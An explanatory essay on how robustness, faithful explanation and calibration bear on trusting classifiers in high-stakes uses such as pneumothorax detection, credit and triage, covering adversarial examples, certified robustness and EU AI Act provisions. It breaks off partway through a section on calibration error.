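# Robustness and Confidence as Requirements for Explaining Classifier Decisions in High-Stakes Domains

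## What an explanation of a classifier's decision is asked to show

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as an X-ray to "diseased" or "healthy". Hospitals use classifiers to help make diagnoses, banks to help predict whether an applicant will repay or default on a loan, and courts to help decide bail by assigning a defendant to a band of risk. Most of these models learn their rule from past cases that people have labelled. In a large neural network, the rule consists of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so the model can get nearly all its test cases right without anyone knowing why.

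Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to supply the reasons for a model's decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define an explanation as whatever details or reasons make the model's working clear to the people who need the explanation. A developer looking for a fault, a radiologist with a patient waiting and a borrower who has just been refused a loan would probably want different explanations.

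Explanations are most needed when there is already reason to doubt a classifier. Classifiers sometimes change their answer when the input changes in a way no expert would notice, which raises the question of whether the model has learned anything about the disease, the borrower or the defendant. An explanation is supposed to answer that question by showing which patterns the model uses.

### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

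A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist looks on a chest X-ray for the thin line of the lung's edge, with no lung markings outside it. Doctors treat many larger pneumothoraces by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain also shows on the X-ray, usually more clearly than the lung's edge.

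Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays from its archive. Many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have a chest drain, so a model can do well in training by detecting drains. Researchers have found real models that rely on them. The drain is an artefact, a pattern that comes from how people collected or processed the data rather than from the disease. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the training labels from an artefact or any other unintended cue.

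An invented miniature of such a model helps to fix the terms. Let *L* be 1 if the film shows the lung's edge standing away from the chest wall, and 0 if it does not. Let *D* be 1 if the film shows a drain. The model computes

*z* = −2 + 1·*L* + 3·*D*

The number *z*, called the logit, can take any value. The model converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and people often read the score as the probability of the class. Comparing the score with a threshold, here 0.5, gives the decision.

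| What the film shows | Logit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign (healthy) | −2 | 0.12 | no pneumothorax |
| Lung's edge only (collapsed, untreated) | −1 | 0.27 | no pneumothorax |
| Drain only (lung has re-expanded) | 1 | 0.73 | pneumothorax |
| Both (collapsed, under treatment) | 2 | 0.88 | pneumothorax |

The model correctly classifies healthy patients and patients under treatment, so its accuracy will look excellent if the archive holds mostly films of these two groups. But it misses untreated patients. In an emergency department, where few people arrive with a drain, it would miss most of the cases the hospital bought it to detect. This kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

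The margin is the distance between a case's score and the threshold, measured in score or in logit. For the film with both signs, the margin is 0.38 in score and 2 in logit. The logit is often the better scale because scores bunch together near 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0.97 to 0.99 changes the logit by about 1.1, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the logit by only 0.08. The margin also depends on the threshold. If the hospital is worried about missed cases and lowers the threshold to 0.25, the untreated patient's score of 0.27 counts as a pneumothorax, which is correct. But the margin is only about 0.1 in logit, so a slightly different exposure could reverse the decision.

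A different exposure is a perturbation, a change to the input that usually should not affect the decision. If someone deliberately makes a slight change that flips the decision, the altered input is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust if its decisions stay the same under a stated set of perturbations. The set has to be stated because no classifier keeps its decision under every change, and none should. A film that shows a collapsed lung should get a different answer from one that does not.

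The drain model might well pass a robustness test, because a drain is a bright object with hard edges and a little noise would not hide it. A robust classifier can therefore still be a bad one, which is partly why we also want an explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation of a classifier's decision comes from a separate method applied after training. The alternative is to read the explanation directly from the model's structure, which only some models allow.

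Feature attribution is the most common form of post hoc explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe it as a list with one number for each input feature, giving that feature's contribution to the decision. In the miniature, going from a film with neither sign to a film with both raises the logit by 4, of which the drain contributes 3 and the lung's edge 1. The contributions add up exactly because the model only adds. In a deep network the features interact, so a method needs a convention for dividing the total among them, such as Shapley values from game theory. Where the features are pixels, software can draw the numbers over the picture as a saliency map. The map shows where the important pixels are, but the viewer has to work out what they depict. A bright patch at the side of the chest could be the edge of the lung or the drain lying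 across it.

A counterfactual is an input changed to see whether the decision changes too. Erasing the drain from the film with both signs lowers the miniature's score from 0.88 to 0.27 and flips the decision. Erasing the lung's edge instead lowers the score only to 0.73. For a borrower, the counterfactual might be the same application with a smaller existing debt. Subhash and colleagues point out that mistakes in an explanation's list of features affect some users more than others. If a borrower acts on a listed feature and the decision stays the same, the explanation has done harm, whereas a scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept false leads as long as the list doesn't miss any real ones.

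Concept-based explanations describe a classifier's decision in terms that experts already use. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first estimates from a chest X-ray whether the lung's edge is visible and whether a drain is present, then computes its decision from those estimates alone. Other methods look for representations of a concept in a trained network. Both kinds of explanation are only as accurate as the match between a concept's name and what the model detects under that name.

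Some models are readable by design. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call them transparent and distinguish three degrees. A person can work through a simulatable model as a whole, as anyone can with the miniature by doing its sum by hand. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. A weighted sum of a million pixels is as simple in form as the miniature, but nobody can read it because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Algorithmic transparency is the weakest degree and requires only that mathematical analysis can establish how the model gets from any input to its output.

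In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that only interpretable models are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the person facing a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even when the explanation and the model give the same answer, they may use different features to reach it. Rudin also denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy when the data have meaningful features, and gives the example of a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS,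 a proprietary risk score that American courts have used.

The usual objection to relying on readable models concerns images. An X-ray lacks the meaningful columns of a table, deep networks do best on images, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance and transparency. Rudin answers that one can build networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, and that anyone who wants to use an opaque model should first show that no readable model does as well.

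Rudin's case looks strong for loans and bail but less settled for X-rays. The claim that an explanation must sometimes be wrong applies best to explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual runs the model itself on a second film, so its result is true for that pair of films, though it may reveal little about the rest. Readability also has a limit, because seeing a flaw in a model does not fix it. Anyone who reads the miniature's formula can see that the drain counts three times as much as the lung, but the untreated patient still gets a score of 0.27 until somebody retrains the model.

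### Four meanings of "confidence"

Writers on this subject use the word "confidence" for at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In practice, confidence most often means the model's score. A score of 0.88 can be read as an 88% chance of pneumothorax only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 88% of the cases scored 0.88 have pneumothorax, and likewise for other scores. The miniature gives every untreated collapse a score of 0.27, though all of these patients have the disease.

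Statisticians use "confidence" to describe the uncertainty of an estimate, and an explanation is often an estimate. Many attribution methods work by sampling, so a feature's attribution might be 2.7 on one run and 3.2 on the next, and it can be reported with a confidence interval. A narrow interval means that the method gives nearly the same result each time, but that result could still be wrong.

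Confidence can also mean a person's trust in the model. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and a plausible explanation can raise trust whether or not it describes the model accurately. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list trustworthiness as a goal separate from confidence. They add that a trustworthy model need not be explainable, and that trustworthiness is hard to quantify.

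Their own use of "confidence" is the fourth. They call it "a generalization of robustness and stability" and say people should assess it in any model they expect to rely on. They draw a consequence for explanation: "Trustworthy interpretations should not be produced by models that are not stable." They conclude that an explainable model should come with information about how confident people can be in it under its working conditions.

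The survey asserts this requirement more than it argues for it, and the requirement is too broad as stated. An unstable model can have an accurate explanation. If a classifier's decision flips whenever the contrast changes, an explanation that reveals its dependence on contrast is correct and useful to a developer. But the instability weakens the inference from "the model used this pattern" to "this pattern is a good reason to think the patient has a pneumothorax". The requirement is therefore sound if it applies only to explanations offered in support of a decision, and not to those used to find faults.

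### From a flipped decision to an answered doubt

An explanation must show robustness because a model whose decision changes when nothing relevant to the disease has changed must be responding, at least in part, to something else. Its decision is then weaker evidence about the patient than its score suggests.

How serious a flip is depends on the case. Some films will score close to any threshold, and small changes will flip them even in the best models. Two good radiologists may disagree about those films as well. A flip is more worrying when the score was far from the threshold, or when changes that nobody can see can flip a large share of ordinary films. Flips can matter even when a model tests as accurate, because hospitals often measure accuracy on films from the same archive as the training data, where the drain predicts the label as well as it did in training. The miniature could score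 very highly on such a test.

An explanation might resolve the doubt by showing that it was either groundless or justified. To do so, it has to meet three conditions, and the drain case shows what goes wrong when each one is missing.

An explanation needs faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. A saliency map that highlights the lung's edge will reassure a radiologist. If the score came from a chest drain in the image, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and reassuring the radiologist makes matters worse.

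An explanation should also be stable, changing little when the input, the random seed or the training run changes in ways that should not matter. If a trace of noise moves the map from the lung to the drain, the radiologist has two accounts and no way to choose between them. Subhash and colleagues add that people who have seen the explanation for one case tend to assume it holds for similar cases. They also note that an explanation can change faster than the model it explains, so a robust decision does not guarantee a stable explanation. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that drew the same outline of the lungs on every film would be stable without explaining any of the decisions.

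The remaining condition is corroboration, meaning support for the pattern from evidence independent of the model and its training data. A faithful and stable explanation establishes that the model uses the drain, but it takes medical knowledge to recognize this as a mistake, because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that a model finds only correlations in its data, and that showing one of them is causal takes considerable prior knowledge. That knowledge is easy to find for the drain. But when a model relies on a lung texture that no textbook mentions, the texture may be an unknown sign of disease or a trace of a particular scanner, and the explanation alone is not enough to determine which.

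Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. What one paper calls "robustness", another calls "stability" or even "fidelity". They sort nearly all the mathematical definitions into four groups. Two correspond to faithfulness and to the stability of explanations, which they call robustness. The other two are compactness, or how much effort it takes to understand an explanation, and homogeneity, or whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

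### What official texts require

The American standards institute NIST comes closest to stating the whole requirement. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for NIST, propose that an explainable system should

- deliver evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
- make these understandable to the people who receive them (meaningful);
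- reflect correctly how it reached the output (explanation accuracy);
- operate only under the conditions of its design, and only when sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, which this literature otherwise calls faithfulness, from decision accuracy, since a system can give a false explanation of a correct decision or a true explanation of a wrong one. They note that standard measures exist for decision accuracy, while measures for explanation accuracy were still under development. Their principle of knowledge limits addresses confidence. In their example, a bird species classifier is given a picture of an apple and should answer that it finds no bird. The counterpart for the pneumothorax model would be a film of a knee or, less obviously, an emergency department film unlike anything in the archive. The principles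 are non-binding guidance and do not mention corroboration.

The duty to give reasons is oldest and most concrete in credit. The NIST report names the US Fair Credit Reporting Act among the laws behind the demand for explanations. The Act requires a lender who refuses someone because of a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. This list is in effect a ranked feature attribution. The Act does not specify how to calculate one factor's effect when several interact, and different attribution methods can rank the factors differently.

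The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed provisions, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that deployers, the organisations using them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require every high-risk system to have this ability.

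*Article 15*, as published on the Commission's site, covers robustness. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, maintain it throughout their life, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The article's cybersecurity provisions name adversarial examples and require measures against them "where appropriate". A decision that flips because of ordinary noise therefore falls under a different paragraph from one that an attacker flips, although both raise much the same doubt about what the model has learned.

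Under Article 86 of the Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171, in Springlex's unofficial copy, says the explanation should be clear and meaningful and give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should let people effectively challenge a decision, and includes credit among its examples. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A refused borrower could therefore invoke it, while a patient whose X-ray was analysed by a pneumothorax detector generally could not.

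As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 15 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products under Annex I. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the 2028 date applies to most medical devices that contain AI (Arthur Cox, *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*). Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly.

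For the X-ray case even 2028 is uncertain. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements and leave the Commission to set specific rules later. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in early December 2026, when the health committee settled its position on the reform, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German Pharmazeutische Zeitung.

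It is unclear whether a borrower could enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The amending regulation neither changes the article nor includes it in the delay, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that define them.

None of these texts prescribes a test. Article 15 does not specify which perturbations to try or how many flipped decisions are too many, and no article or principle sets how faithful an explanation must be. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to "encourage". The technical standards meant to fill in the detail are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the postponement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in a legal analysis of the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity, identify shortcomings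 in the provisions and difficulties in implementing them in light of recent machine-learning research.

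## Measuring how small a change flips the decision

Researchers usually define a set of perturbations by a distance measure and a radius. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the standard definition, in which a classifier is robust at an input *x*, for a radius *r*, if it makes the same decision for every input whose distance from *x* is at most *r*. A single input within that radius that gets a different decision is enough to show that the classifier is not robust at *x* for that radius.

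The choice of distance determines which changes a given radius allows. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Under the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel, a radius of 0.004 lets every pixel in a film change by up to 0.004. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a given radius allows either a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. For a loan application, the distance could instead be the number of altered answers. But a radius of one answer then includes an application that differs only in listing an income of zero, and a lender would want that change to flip the decision.

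A distance therefore only approximates the changes that should not matter, and anyone who uses one has to justify the choice. The precision of the measuring instrument sometimes provides a justification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.004. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that. The counterpart for a loan might be rounding a salary to the nearest hundred.

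Judging whether a larger change should affect the decision takes domain knowledge. A slightly different exposure is harmless on a chest X-ray, within limits that a radiographer could state. Stain variation is a routine nuisance on tissue slides but has no meaning on an X-ray. Swapping a patient's gender should not affect advice about a sprained wrist, but it may well affect advice about abdominal pain. When argument does not settle whether a change should matter, a tester can show experts both versions and see whether their decision changes.

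### How tiny changes add up

Spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters long before deep networks were a concern. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers could also be fooled, by changes that were hard to see. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found one for every image they tried in every network they studied. One network for handwritten digits misclassified all its training images after changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, but random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

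Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as many people had thought. Even a model that only adds up its inputs is vulnerable, they argued, if it has enough of them.

Suppose a pneumothorax detector takes a film of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176, and computes its logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. One film gets a score of 0.82, which is a logit of about 1.52. Now change every pixel by 0.004, roughly one grey level, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Every one of these changes pushes the logit down, and together they move it by

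0.004 × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 2.0

The logit falls to about −0.49 and the score to about 0.38, so the decision flips. The film looks the same as before.

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 224 here, so the total is about 0.004 × 0.01 × 224, or 0.009. (This assumes all the weights are the same size; if they vary, the figure is somewhat higher.) The score moves by about 0.001. So two changes of the same size per pixel can differ more than two hundredfold in their effect.

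Goodfellow and colleagues observed this in a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of images altered by 0.25 per pixel in the worst direction. The alteration had to be much larger than in the X-ray example because the digit images have only 784 pixels, but people could still read the altered digits.

Researchers disagree about whether the number of pixels causes the flip. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) attributes it to a decision boundary that lies close to the data, whatever the number of pixels. Many lines can separate two classes perfectly, and some pass very near the examples. The X-ray model shows why this is a fair point. Its weights respond to real differences between films as strongly as to malicious ones, so a film that differed from a healthy one by 0.1 in every pixel, in the direction of the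 weights, would have a logit about 50 higher. A shift of 2.0 would then hardly matter. The flip therefore needs both many pixels and a small margin. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples became consistently easier to make as image resolution rose, but leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

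Small changes can also flip the decisions of medical classifiers. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modeled on leading systems of the time, for diabetic eye disease, melanoma, and pneumothorax on chest X-rays. They attacked each with imperceptible changes, with and without full access to the model, and report that both kinds of attack were highly successful.

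### Search, noise and proof

The three common ways to measure how easily a decision flips give very different impressions for the film in the linear example, again with all weights the same size.

| Measure | Result for the film with score 0.82 |
|---|---|
| Worst-case search | flips once every pixel changes by 0.003 |
| Probability of a flip under random changes of ±0.004 | practically zero |
| Certified radius, with noise of 0.25 per pixel | no flip within a Euclidean distance of 0.68 |

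All three results are correct. A change of 0.003 in each of 50,176 pixels has a Euclidean size of 0.68, so the first and last rows describe the same boundary in different units. Random changes almost never reach that boundary, because the margin is about 170 times the shift they typically cause.

A worst-case search looks for a flip inside the radius using the model's gradients, which show how the score responds to each pixel. For a linear model, one step finds the worst case exactly. For a deep network, the search can miss a flip that exists, so a good result may only mean that the search was weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured the second figure only against their one-step search. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*,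 note that stronger searches later broke many defences that had seemed sound. Exact methods can determine whether a flip exists, but at the time of that paper nobody had made them work on networks larger than moderate size. Finding a flip also doesn't show how often one would occur in practice.

The probability of a flip is a more practical measure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a classifier labels an input correctly after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. To estimate it, one perturbs the input many times and counts how often the label is correct. This method can miss rare flips. If 300 randomly perturbed copies of a film produce no flip, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

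The figure also depends heavily on the distribution. Independent noise is the mildest choice because its effects cancel, whereas blur or a wrong exposure changes many pixels together. If all the pixels in the linear example become brighter by 0.004, the logit can change by anywhere from 0 to 2.0, depending on how the positive and negative weights balance. A test with independent noise may therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier handles images from a badly adjusted X-ray machine.

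A certified radius is a guarantee that no flip exists within a certain distance. Randomized smoothing obtains one by replacing the classifier with another. To classify a film, a program makes many copies, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on them all and takes the most common decision. Suppose there are two classes and the winning one takes a share *p* of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its decision within a Euclidean distance of

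*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share *p* of the bell curve to lie below it. It is 1.28 for *p* = 0.90 and 2.33 for *p* = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, these values give an *R* of about 0.32 and 0.58. At *p* = 0.5, where the noisy copies split evenly, *R* is zero.

The proof starts from the fact that moving the film by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the winning class has a share *p* of the original cloud, its share falls most when the classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. In that case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(*p*). Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds even for a network that nobody can analyse. For a linear model the guarantee is exact, so the table's certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

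The guarantee takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute *p* exactly for a network. Cohen and colleagues instead ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network to estimate a lower bound on *p*, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, this took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1, the classifier was right on only 44% of images and certifiably right within a radius of 3 on 12%.

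These radii also cover only small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 grey levels each. A radius of 0.32, spread evenly over the X-ray film, is about a third of a grey level per pixel, so it would not cover the change in the linear example.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that keeps using the original gets no guarantee. It covers only Euclidean distance, and rotating a film by two degrees usually changes the pixel values far more than any certified radius allows. Smoothing may even make the network rely more on the wrong evidence, because a bright chest drain is easier to detect under heavy noise than the lung's faint edge.

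### Medical images under blur and regeneration

Zhang and colleagues used the probabilistic measure to test two common networks on a benchmark of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of clean test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on clean images, but its robustness was barely higher under motion blur, at 40.74%, and no higher under saturation changes.

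This is good evidence that accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy on degraded ones. It is weaker evidence of a fault in the networks, because Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether a pathologist could still read the blurred images. If the blur had removed the cell boundaries, an expert would have failed too.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) did include such a check in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays, steering it towards versions that a classifier would misclassify. This still searches for the worst case, but among plausible X-rays instead of arbitrary pixel changes. They measured the damage by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased X-ray above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For atelectasis, a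 partial collapse of the lung, one network's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 and another's from 0.76 to 0.56. In a task with many diseases, three networks that had scored between 0.78 and 0.83 fell below 0.5.

A clinician then compared the redrawn films with the originals. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis films and 73.8% of the films in the multi-disease task. The atelectasis result is strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something other than the disease. The multi-disease result is much weaker evidence, because the redrawing changed the clinician's reading of about a quarter of the films, and the classifiers may have been right to change their decisions on those. Pal and colleagues call the clinical check an initial assessment and want more radiologists to repeat it.

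Pal and colleagues' results give a reason not to rely on a single robustness test. The network that fell from 0.76 to 0.56 still scored 0.73 and 0.75 under two standard pixel attacks, so anyone who had tested it with those alone would have called it robust. They also tried defences. Smoothing or compressing the films made almost no difference to one network's results on the redrawn films, and retraining it on altered films raised its AUROC only from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 on clean films.

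### Triage advice and the wording of a message

Text has no natural measure of distance, so researchers define the perturbations directly. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite descriptions of patients. Some rewritings swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the patient sound unsure or more colourful, and others turned the case into a dialogue with an AI doctor or a summary of such a dialogue. Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about the resulting 800 texts: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. No student saw two versions of the same case.

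Gourabathina and colleagues found that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original text helps predict the answer to the rewritten one. But a model that gives the same answer to every case has a mutual information of zero, even though it is perfectly stable. These models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource, so part of the gap between models and students may come from the choice of measure.

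*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, has a better design. It uses 6,232 texts, the answers of five language models, and 7,356 annotations from ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. It treats the physicians' majority answer to the original text as correct. The changes to the texts were mild. In one example, a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after a sneeze writes instead that they "really sometimes hurt". Before any rewriting, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians at 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16.

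To guard against the possibility that the rewriting had changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, accuracy then fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, which had been the least accurate to begin with. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, though that comparison is not quite fair, because the selection had removed the cases where their majority answer changed. The subset still shows that some models change their advice where physicians as a group do not.

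These losses probably understate the number of flips, since a change from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. All five models are well behind those in use in December 2026, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

### From sensitivity to distrust

Why should any of this reduce trust in a classifier that is usually right? The argument has four premises.

1. The perturbation leaves alone everything that bears on the right answer.
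2. It flips the decision in many ordinary cases.
3. If so, the decision depends partly on things that have no bearing on the right answer.
4. Accuracy on a test set is evidence about future cases only if those other things vary in use as they did in the test, and the people relying on the classifier usually do not know whether they will.

Test accuracy alone is therefore not enough reason to rely on the decision. Goodfellow and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, which these premises do not support. They took adversarial examples to suggest that classifiers do not learn the "true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. The linear X-ray model's sensitivity comes as much from how it combines the evidence as from what it counts as evidence, so it could have its largest weights along the lung's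 edge, where a radiologist would want them, and still flip its decision when thousands of tiny changes add up.

The measurements above are relevant only to the second premise. The first premise needs separate support in each case, and it can be false even when the change is invisible, because some patterns that people cannot see may predict the disease.

One strong objection is that worst cases rarely occur unless someone constructs them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds, and in the linear example random noise of the same size has no chance of causing a flip. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also give a reason to think that nearby errors are unremarkable. On an artificial dataset, they proved that a model's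 error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest error. The limit is the same for every model with that error rate, and the networks they trained came close to it. So on those data a model that makes even a few mistakes must have one close to most inputs, and finding it reveals little beyond the error rate. Nobody knows how far this result applies to X-rays.

In medicine and credit, someone may well have a motive to manipulate a classifier's input. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they expect insurers to ask for an algorithm's confirmation of a diagnosis before they pay. X-rays are also easier to attack than street scenes, because hospitals take them in standard positions and exposures. Where there is no adversary, a flip found by worst-case search does not show that a classifier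 is unreliable in everyday use. Flips under blur or a change of tone can still be evidence of unreliability, because they happen without an adversary.

Another objection is that human experts vary too, and the triage studies support it. In the 2025 study, the medical students' recommendations changed less than the models' when gender or style changed, but more when format changed. When the students read a summary of a conversation instead of the original description, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' answers stayed about the same on average. In the 2026 study, the physicians agreed with the reference answer on tests and referrals 92.1% of the time for original texts and 84.5% for colourful ones, although the mix of cases differed between the two. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree about well-defined tasks.

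This is a good reason not to demand perfect stability, but it is not a reason to trust the classifier's decision more. Anyone choosing between a classifier and a doctor should test both with the same changes. Different doctors will often make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch them, whereas a classifier installed in fifty hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them. A second classifier may not help much, because Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, including some with a different design or different training images.

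The hardest objection to answer is that some tiny changes *should* flip the decision. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every classifier that takes real-valued inputs and gives more than one answer has points where an arbitrarily small change flips the decision, because the decision has to change somewhere between an input in one class and an input in another. They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, which seems too strong. Their result rules out guaranteeing the same radius at every possible input, but it doesn't rule out a certificate for one film with a radius computed for that film.

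Still, a flip near a decision boundary is a fault only if the boundary is in the wrong place. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist if the input has a larger margin under the true rule than under the model. Nobody can write down the true rule for X-rays, so expert judgement has to be used instead, which makes the clinician's check in Pal and colleagues' study a necessary part of the measurement.

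A classifier can also be too robust. Suppose the lung's edge on a chest X-ray is a faint line of 100 pixels, each 8 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and there is no other sign of a collapse. Erasing the line is a change of Euclidean size √100 × 8/255, or about 0.31. If a smoothed classifier reports a pneumothorax with a certified radius of 0.32, it is guaranteed to still report one after the line is erased. So a hospital that tests whether a classifier's decision holds under harmless changes should also remove the evidence from some X-rays and check that the decision flips.

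## Checking whether the model's confidence can be relied on

To check whether a classifier is well calibrated, a tester takes labelled cases not used in training, sorts them into bins by score, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its cases that are positive.

Suppose 1,000 films score near 0.9 and 720 of them show a pneumothorax. The observed frequency is 0.72, about 0.18 below the score, so the model is overconfident at that level. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because the standard error of a frequency from 1,000 cases is only about 0.014. With ten films the same comparison would mean little, because even if the model were perfectly calibrated, seven or fewer would show a pneumothorax about 7% of the time.

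A reliability diagram plots the frequency in each bin against its average score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and the bin above lies 0.18 below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds. The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes this into account by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the cases:

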